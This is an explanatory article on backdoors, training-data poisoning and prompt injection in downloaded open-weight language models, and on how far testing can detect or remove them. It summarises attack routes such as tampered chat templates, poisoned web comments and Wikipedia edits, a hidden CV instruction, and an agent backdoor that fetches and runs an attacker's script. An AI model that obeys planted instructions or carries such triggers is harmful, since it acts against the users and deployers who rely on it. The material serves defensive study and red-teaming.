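# Backdoors, data poisoning and prompt injection in third-party open-weight models, and how to red-team them

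## What a downloaded model contains and how it can be attacked

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, and writes by repeating that step. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run, though its training data usually isn't published. Large developers publish these models, and other companies and hobbyists train them further, compress them and upload their own versions, mostly to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. An organisation that wants to run a model on its own hardware will often install one of these versions, made by someone it has never dealt with.

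A downloaded model may contain a backdoor, meaning that somebody has tampered with it so that a hidden cue triggers behaviour the organisation never asked for. A model that is exactly as its makers left it may still be vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which it obeys instructions that a stranger planted in an email or a web page. The two attacks require different access, and a precaution against one does little against the other.

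### The files

The weights make up most of a download's size. They are tables of numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted. A configuration file gives the shape of the network, such as its number of layers and the size of its vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the company's Transformers library builds a network of that shape, fills it with random numbers and then overwrites them with the downloaded weights. The download also includes a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number, because the network works only on numbers.

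A downloaded model also comes with a chat template. A chat model still works by continuing a single string of tokens, so the template combines the separate messages from the user, assistant and application developer into one string, adding markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two models that share a base model but expect different markers, and either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. Each model therefore ships with its own template, a small program in the Jinja language with conditions and loops. The Transformers library saves the template beside the tokenizer as a text file, which Hugging Face notes that users can edit directly.

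Some models also include Python code because the standard library has no code for their architecture. The library won't run this code unless the user turns on an option to trust remote code, and Hugging Face advises pinning the download to an exact revision in case the code changes later. Weights files can carry code too. Python's pickle, the older storage format, can run commands while the file loads. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers, and the library uses it by default when a repository offers it. In a post on its research into backdoor detection, Microsoft treats hidden code as ordinary malware, for which scanners exist. Attackers have put files containing such code on public hubs. A backdoor in the weights has no code to scan, because it is a pattern in the numbers that the network learned the same way it learned everything else.

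People who run models on a laptop or a single server usually get these pieces together in one file. GGUF, a popular format for local use, holds the weights, tokenizer settings, chat template and architecture details. The weights have usually been quantized, meaning they are stored at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware.

### Where someone can interfere

Attackers can first tamper with a model through its pretraining data, the trillions of tokens from which a base model learns language. Developers scrape much of this data from the web. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Attackers can next target the fine-tuning data, smaller sets of worked examples and human ratings that teach the base model to follow instructions.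 Developers often gather these from many contributors, any of whom could add malicious examples.

An attacker can also tamper with the finished weights. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes BadEdit, which directly rewrites a small part of the parameters. It also describes attacks that hide a backdoor in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that people share and attach to a model they already have.

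Packaging is the last step. The original developers typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers make the compressed GGUF versions that people run. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories. Users take a high download count as a sign of safety, and no mechanism verifies that a re-uploaded chat template matches the original. The paper's attack exploits this gap by adding fewer than ten lines to the template. These lines check the user's latest message for a phrase and, if it is there, insert a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt. The attack doesn't change the weights, so comparing them with the ones the attacker downloaded would not reveal it.

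Someone who fine-tunes a public model and uploads the result controls that training from start to finish, and the template attack needs no training at all. NIST describes poisoning attacks as difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker must control the training process. That is fair for an outsider trying to tamper with a large developer's data, but it applies poorly to third-party models. NIST lists maliciously built models as a separate risk.

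### Backdoors and poisoned data

A backdoor is a hidden rule, in a model or its files, that makes the model do what an attacker chose when it receives a particular input, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The behaviour that the trigger sets off is called the payload. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan". *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea in neural networks to work by Geigel in 2013.

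Data poisoning means adding chosen examples to training data to change what the model learns. It is the usual way to install a backdoor in the weights, but it does not always create one. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that kept learning from its conversations, in less than 24 hours without using a secret cue.

For a harmless example of a backdoor, suppose someone wants a model that answers in English except when the question contains the words "marmalade regatta", in which case it should answer in French. They start from an ordinary training set of English questions and answers. They take some further questions, insert the phrase into each and pair them with French answers. Then they train on everything together. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write the general form like this:

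$$D_{\text{poison}} = \{(g(x_j, t),\, y_j^*)\}_{j=1}^{N_p}, \qquad D = D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}}$$

Here $x_j$ is an ordinary input, $t$ is the trigger, $g$ is the operation that applies the trigger to the input, and $y_j^*$ is the answer the attacker wants. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p(y \mid x, \theta),$$

which is to say the parameters that make the listed answers as probable as possible. A model that always replied in English would score badly on the poisoned pairs, and one that always replied in French would score badly on the clean ones. Only a model whose language depends on the phrase does well on both, and so training pushes the parameters towards that dependence. The procedure is the same one that every honest fine-tune uses. Nothing in it need alert a developer who does not know that some of the examples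 are poisoned.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples or tokens that are poisoned. A relatively small share can be enough for an attack to work. Iwahana and colleagues used 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones in their main experiments, a rate of about 1%.

Real payloads can be much harder to notice than a change of language. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When a short, meaningless prefix was added, the models agreed with whatever the user proposed. Without the prefix they still answered about 88% of questions correctly, so a tester who did not know it would have seen normal performance. One prefix was four tokens long, and the model had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ strings of that length, far too many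 to find by guessing. That number somewhat overstates the difficulty, because Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too.

A trigger can take forms other than a fixed string. Iwahana and colleagues tested backdoors that respond to a literary style, such as Shakespearean English, or to a particular sentence structure. *You Are the Trigger* cites others triggered by small pieces scattered across a conversation, and one triggered by fine-tuning the model. In that last case, an organisation could test the downloaded model thoroughly, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own work.

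### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection targets a model while it is in use, regardless of who trained it. An application normally combines its developer's instructions and outside text into a single prompt. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a hypothetical recruiting tool that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

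A model can follow instructions planted in its data because its only input is a string of tokens, and nothing in that string firmly separates instructions from data. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers solved it with queries that keep the command separate from the data. David C doubts that language models will ever have as complete a fix. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions over anything in the data, but this only makes the model less likely to follow the planted text. If the model can use tools, the worst case is the same as if the attacker could use those tools directly.

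The CV is a case of indirect prompt injection: a third party writes the text, and the person using the model is often the one who suffers. In direct prompt injection the user types the overriding instructions, for instance to make a shop's assistant drop the rules its developer gave it. A jailbreak is a prompt by which the user gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. The programmer Simon Willison complained in a post, Willison (2024), that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The terms do overlap, since NIST classes jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack and notes that planted text can use the same techniques. It helps to ask who is attacking whom. A jailbreaking user works against restrictions that the developer or deployer set, whereas in an indirect injection a stranger works against the user. (With open weights, a person bent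 on misuse may not bother with jailbreaks, because anyone who holds the parameters can try to train the refusals away.)

The attacks differ mainly in the access they require. A backdoor requires earlier access to the training data, the weights or the files distributed with them. An indirect injection requires only that the model read something the attacker wrote, and a jailbreak requires only that the attacker can type to the model. Getting a model from a careful and honest source therefore lowers the risk of a backdoor but doesn't change the risk of injection. Filters on incoming text can help against injection but can miss backdoors. Fogel and colleagues point out that these filters cannot catch an instruction added by a tampered chat template, because it is never part of the incoming text. Poisoned weights need no instruction, only a trigger that may look like an ordinary phrase. An attacker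 could also combine a backdoor with indirect injection by planting the backdoor's trigger on a page the model is likely to read.

### Counting successes and mistakes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If 200 test questions contain the trigger "marmalade regatta" and the model answers 190 of them in French, the ASR is 95%. For a backdoor, the ASR means little without the model's accuracy on inputs that lack the trigger, because an owner would soon notice if that accuracy had dropped.

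Experimenters choose what counts as a successful attack. Khilar counts a success when the model follows the user's wrong suggestion. Iwahana and colleagues count one when the model does not refuse a harmful request that contains the trigger. They identify refusals by keywords, so they would count a refusal in unusual words as a successful attack. They used 99 test requests, so one answer changes the result by about one percentage point.

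A detector can flag a clean model (a false positive) or miss a backdoored one (a false negative). The counts below are invented and describe a detector that checks 1,000 models, 20 of which have backdoors.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 18 | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Clean | 49 (false positives) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 90% of the backdoored models (18 of 20) and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones (49 of 980). Most of its 67 alarms are therefore false, because clean models are so much more common. This is why Microsoft says a practical scanner must have a low false positive rate. Of the 933 models that raise no alarm, two have backdoors, or about 0.2%, compared with 2% before the test. This reduction holds only if the attackers used the kinds of backdoor the detector was tested on.

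### What the deployer has and lacks

Someone who has a model's weights can do far more with it than someone who can only use it through an API. They can run it on any input as often as they like, record its internal activations, calculate how each parameter affects the output, and train it further. Microsoft's scanner needs this access, so it does not work on models available only through an API.

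Deployers usually don't have the training data, so they cannot search it for poisoned pairs. They also don't know the trigger, the payload, or whether there is a backdoor at all. Researchers differ in how much they assume a defender knows. Iwahana and colleagues assume the defender knows the attacker's goal, such as getting harmful requests answered, but not the trigger. Microsoft wants detection to work without knowing either. Khilar's method needs no hint about the backdoor and never runs the suspect model, but it does need a trusted copy of the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. Detection scores are hard to compare without knowing what information and models each defender had.

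The trusted copy, or reference model, can be the hardest of these to come by. If the suspect is a fine-tune of a well-known model, the deployer can often download the original and subtract one set of weights from the other:

$$\Delta W = W - W_{\text{ref}}$$

Subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights shows exactly what the fine-tune changed. Most of the difference will concern the ordinary task, and any backdoor the fine-tune added must be in the rest. But the subtraction can't rule out a backdoor that was already in the original. If the first developer's own release is suspect, there may be no clean copy to subtract.

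## What theory says about finding a hidden backdoor

A deployer without a clean copy for comparison can still run the suspect model on many inputs and study its weights. Simple arithmetic limits how much they can learn from running it. Cryptographers have proved further limits, some of which hold even if the deployer can read every weight.

### Guessing the trigger

Suppose a tester lists 24,000 tokens that might serve as a trigger and adds each one to 150 ordinary prompts, because the payload may appear on only some requests. The model then has to generate 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million answers. If the trigger is two tokens in a particular order, there are 24,000², or 576 million, candidates. The times below assume a server that produces 100 answers a second.

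| Trigger length | Candidates | Generations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 10 hours |
| 2 tokens | 576 million | 86 billion | 27 years |
| 3 tokens | 14 trillion | 2,100 trillion | 660,000 years |

Someone must also judge the answers, which is hard without knowing the payload. The table covers only short strings, so such a search would miss a trigger that is a topic or a literary style.

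A real search can take less work than this, partly because an incomplete trigger often activates the backdoor. A tester who has the weights can also use trigger inversion, which means calculating how small changes to the input would affect the output and using the results to move towards a likely trigger.

### What a clean test proves

Testers more often sample than search. They run the model on $n$ random prompts and count the failures. If the model fails on a share $p$ of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

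$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. So 300 tests without a failure bound the rate at about 1%, and 3,000 bound it at about 0.1%. Because the tests must be independent, 300 rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than 300 separate questions. The bound also applies only to prompts from the distribution that the tester sampled.

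A backdoor exploits that second condition. Suppose the trigger phrase "marmalade regatta" appears in one ordinary prompt in a million. A sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it, so a backdoored model would almost certainly pass. The bound would still be correct, since the model fails on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. But after deployment an attacker can send the phrase as often as they like, and the model may fail every time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy on held-back applications, but random spot checks will miss what the model does on rare inputs.

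### Triggers that only the attacker can make

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be built so that the bank would not find those rare inputs by searching for them. They compare an honest training procedure with a malicious one that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two procedures' models with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

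Undetectability can be black-box, where the detector can only query the model, or white-box, where the detector can also inspect the architecture and every weight.

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which software publishers use to prove that an update is really theirs. A signer keeps one key private and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can check the signatures with a second, public key, but cannot feasibly forge one. The attacker builds such a check into the model. It treats part of each input as a message $w$, one bit as the answer $y$ that the attacker wants, and another part as a signature $\sigma$:

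$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the original model, whose answers run from −1 to +1, and $\tilde h$ is the backdoored one. The two differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the private key would have forged a signature, so if the signatures are secure, no feasible amount of testing will expose a difference. Blocking an old trigger found in the logs doesn't help either, because the attacker, who alone has the private key, can sign a new message.

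This theorem applies to any model. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The construction doesn't hide the signature check, though, so someone who studied the weights might recognise it. They would then know that the model had a backdoor but still be unable to trigger it.

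### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

The white-box theorems in the same paper cover much simpler networks. The main one concerns random Fourier features, a method that uses a single hidden layer. The weights $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ of that layer are random numbers that training never changes, and training sets only the output weights $w_i$. The classifier's decision is the sign of

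$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

where $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the inner product: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. The attacker picks a secret vector $s$ and generates the $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is always very close to a half-integer such as 3/2 or 7/2. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts each cosine by an odd multiple of $\pi$, which reverses its sign:

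$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x+s\rangle + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the decision flips. To anyone without $s$, the doctored weights look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that the theorem gives the auditor the training data as well as the weights, and deployers usually lack that data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of high-dimensional data.

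The cosine construction has two weaknesses as an attack. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can recover $s$ by subtracting one version from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial inputs than the attacker can with it, so the backdoor, though well hidden, gives the attacker no real advantage.

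Neither white-box theorem covers a language model, which has many layers, nearly all of them changed by training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proofs don't carry over because they need a clean network's weights to follow a known random distribution, and nobody can write one down for a pre-trained model.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, get around this with indistinguishability obfuscation, which cryptographically scrambles a program without changing what it does. Their white-box result holds for deep networks trained by any method, and they extend the approach to language models using steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking text. But they assume that honest developers also obfuscate their networks before release, and an obfuscated file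 would look very odd among ordinary open-weight models. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical", and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* still calls this kind of obfuscation impractical.

Bogdanov and colleagues hide a backdoor without obfuscation. Their clean and backdoored networks are so similar statistically that even a detector with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess. The networks can be deep, but the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. For any input, the backdoor key lets its holder find a distant input that the network maps to almost the same output. This might fool a system that matches images, but it is different from a trigger phrase that makes a chatbot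 misbehave.

### Unelicitable backdoors in transformers

*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the method compiles cryptographic operations directly into the weights, with no poisoned training data. "Unelicitable" means that a defender who has the whole model still cannot find an input that sets off the payload.

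A one-way function shows how this is possible. Websites use one so that they don't have to store passwords. They store only the function's output for each password and compare it with the output for whatever the user types. A network could store the output for its trigger in the same way and apply the function to each incoming text. Someone who read the stored value could not work backwards to the trigger, but they could still guess it. The ten-hour search above would find a one-word trigger, just as guessing finds a weak password, so the protection works only if the trigger is too long or too random to guess.

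*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that this construction falls short of full white-box undetectability, so an auditor might be able to tell that something is wrong with the weights. That could be enough for a deployer, who can reject a model without learning its trigger. It helps little if a red team's only method is to provoke bad behaviour.

### Backdoors learned from poisoned examples

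Most backdoors studied in language models come from poisoned training data, but none of the constructions above uses poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning would usually fail their test of undetectability, because existing statistical methods can detect its traces.

Kaneko proves a more precise limit: poisoning cannot teach a model a rule for recognising triggers that a defender with the same number of labelled examples could not feasibly learn. Training on poisoned examples is itself a way of learning that rule. If the attacker's examples are enough to teach it to a model, the defender could run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. If the rule is too hard for any efficient learner, the attacker's training can't install it either.

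Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the backdoor was meant to fire when the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models separated triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The defenders' models reached 85% to 93%. He then made the rule depend on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attackers' models partly memorised their training examples, but on new inputs both sides' models did no better than chance.

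The defender in this theorem starts with labelled examples of the trigger, which a deployer checking a newly downloaded model generally lacks. Kaneko acknowledges this, and part of his second experiment replaces the true labels with ones obtained through trigger inversion. The backdoor fired only if a prompt contained all of $k$ chosen strings. With one or two strings, the inverted labels worked as well as the true ones. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The inversion also searched for inputs that made the model produce one particular sentence, and a deployer wouldn't know which sentence to look for.

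The proof also requires that the rule reach the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. A stranger who uploads a model can edit its weights directly, so this condition need not hold. The theorem is therefore reassuring about the attacks researchers have mostly studied, but it does not rule out a cryptographic backdoor planted by a sophisticated uploader. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness.

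### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A deployer who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might still be able to clean it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. They begin with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program compute

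$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

in three steps. All three are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). That is worse than asking once, but the user can repeat the calculation with new values of $u$ and take the most common answer, which soon makes an error very unlikely.

The same idea can neutralise a backdoor if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial. In the linear case, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through the input and extrapolates from those answers, ignoring the model's answer on the input itself. The attacker can't choose these points, even if they chose the input, and a model that is accurate on average will answer most of them correctly. This works even on undetectable backdoors and needs no access to the weights. The proofs don't yet help with general-purpose language models, because tasks such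 as replying to an email have no known pattern of this kind.

Further training isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. The signature check described earlier stays inactive on ordinary data, so fine-tuning on that data may give the training algorithm no reason to change it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, never alters it. The rebuilt network runs three copies of the original and outputs their majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one vote, so the output stays the same, every gradient is zero, and training leaves the weights unchanged. A deployer would soon notice that fine-tuning did nothing, so this result is more a warning about what can be proved than a likely attack.

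Another defence is to leave the model as it is and check each input when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and must alter a function so that its answer changes on the trigger and on almost no other input. The defender then sees one input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. The defender can learn the function's normal behaviour from random examples, predict its answer on that input, and reject the input if the real answer differs. This defence is feasible for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists, under cryptographic assumptions that include obfuscation. A trained transformer belongs to no class with a known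 efficient learner, but it isn't an arbitrary circuit either, so neither result settles whether this kind of defence would work for one.

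## Experiments with poisoned training data

Researchers have estimated how much poisoned data a backdoor attack needs by poisoning data themselves and training models on it. About 250 documents were enough to install a simple backdoor during pretraining, and a few dozen examples were enough during fine-tuning. Harmful backdoors that were installed during pretraining and still worked in the finished model required far more poisoned data.

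### A fixed number of documents

Researchers used to describe pretraining attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, often 0.1%. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text, so larger models seemed harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. The paper was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

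The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

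Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, a short made-up tag, and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the tag appeared in its prompt. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how hard text is to predict. A value of 50 means that each token was about as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while the models' output without it stayed coherent. The attack failed with 100 documents.

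The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. For each standard training set, the table shows what share those tokens make up and how many such documents an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the set.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
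| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If an attack needs 250 documents whatever the size of the training run, the attacker's work stays the same as runs grow, while the developer collects text from more places where someone could have planted poisoned documents. If it instead needed 0.1% of the data, poisoning the largest model would take 22 times as many documents as poisoning the smallest, and bigger training runs would be safer. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, 250 documents would make up about 0.000004%, but nobody has shown that 250 would still be enough at that size.

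Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German instead of producing gibberish. They took a published half-trained version of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and continued its training with examples that changed language after a trigger, varying the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack had similar success rates in models trained on the same number of poisoned examples, however much clean text was mixed in. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made the attack somewhat less efficient, perhaps because the model needs several separate updates to learn the rule.

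Both payloads are harmless, though, and the largest models tested had 13 billion parameters. In its own summary of the work, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with "low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also note that they did not show a backdoor surviving the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which a complete attack would require.

### Getting poison into the data

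An outsider must first get those documents into a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes two ways to do it. In the first, the attacker buys expired domains on a dataset's list of web addresses, the risk that NIST also notes. This works because developers download the content some time after a curator has checked it. The second method targets sites that publish periodic snapshots for reuse, such as Wikipedia. An attacker who edits an article just before the snapshot gets the edit into the training data, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site.

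Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of one open training set. From these two figures, Zhang, Rando and colleagues concluded in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that an attacker could poison just under 0.3% of that set through Wikipedia alone.

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, and many of those let strangers leave comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They looked at about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the saved copies with poisoned ones and ran the pages through the tools that built an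 open dataset called Dolma 3. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still held one passed the later filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail simply because the page has no comments. An attacker who went only to pages that do would need about 6,300, which is well within reach of automated posting.

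That figure is probably too low for a real attack. Graf and colleagues didn't post their comments on live sites, where spam filters might have blocked them, and they tested only one set of filters. Their comments also averaged 37.5 words, while the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough. Graf and colleagues also found that automated advertisements don't work as a route, because they load only after the page does and Common Crawl's saved copies don't include their text.

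### Surviving the rest of training

After pretraining, developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples and continues with a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist through both stages.

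"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" tested four attacks separately on models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. The models were trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then given ordinary, clean post-training. In three of the attacks, a trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt (which might contain confidential instructions) or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another, or state something false as fact, for all users.

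Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor was the most durable. The models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and the backdoor still worked when Zhang and colleagues cut the poisoned share of the training data to 0.001%. The backdoor for harmful requests did not make the models less safe than clean models, though its trigger still changed what they wrote, often into broken text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, were too weak to learn a coherent harmful response.

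Later results are mixed. In a small test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their language-switching models on German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared from the Pythia model. But those examples directly contradicted the payload, and a defender who didn't know the payload would not know to include them. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favor one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After pretraining, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favored the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of this effect, reducing the figures to 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one. Smaller models retained more of the effect.

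### Gibberish and harmful payloads

These results support the objection that the figure of 250 documents comes from an unusually easy payload, gibberish. The model only has to learn to produce random text after the trigger. Complying with a harmful request or running a damaging command requires a coherent response that fits the situation. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor survived post-training at 0.001% poison, while the backdoor for harmful requests failed even at 0.1%.

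In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the objection with a payload that would do real damage, a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that script at any time, so one fixed command gives lasting control over the victim's machine. The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens each and turned them into agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. All the post-training data was clean.

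Some of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note that mentioned the command as a routine installation step. The prose worked far better. With one trigger, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the conversations teach a habit, which later training overwrites, while the prose teaches something more like a fact, which later training leaves in place. Zhang and colleagues had used only imitated conversations, which may partly explain why their harmful backdoor failed.

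Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an employee's normal request. The table shows the results at the end of training, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned with prose.

| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
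|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

To calculate these percentages, Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If every run had an independent 8% chance of producing the command, about 93% of prompts would count as successes. The 92.7% therefore doesn't mean that the agent usually produces the command, but it is still the relevant figure for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of runs, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

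Post-training does not reliably remove a harmful payload. But the poison here was 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million tokens, or about half a million of these fairly short documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents, in a single training run, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, again counting any success in 32 tries. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The experiments differ in other ways, most of all in that Souly and colleagues measured success before any post-training. Even so, a harmful payload that has to survive post-training seems to need much more poison. Hu and colleagues also trained every model on the same amount of data, so their results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters for this kind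 of attack.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. The backdoors in the table grew much stronger with size, but the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models. The payloads were very different, and none of these models had more than 4 billion parameters.

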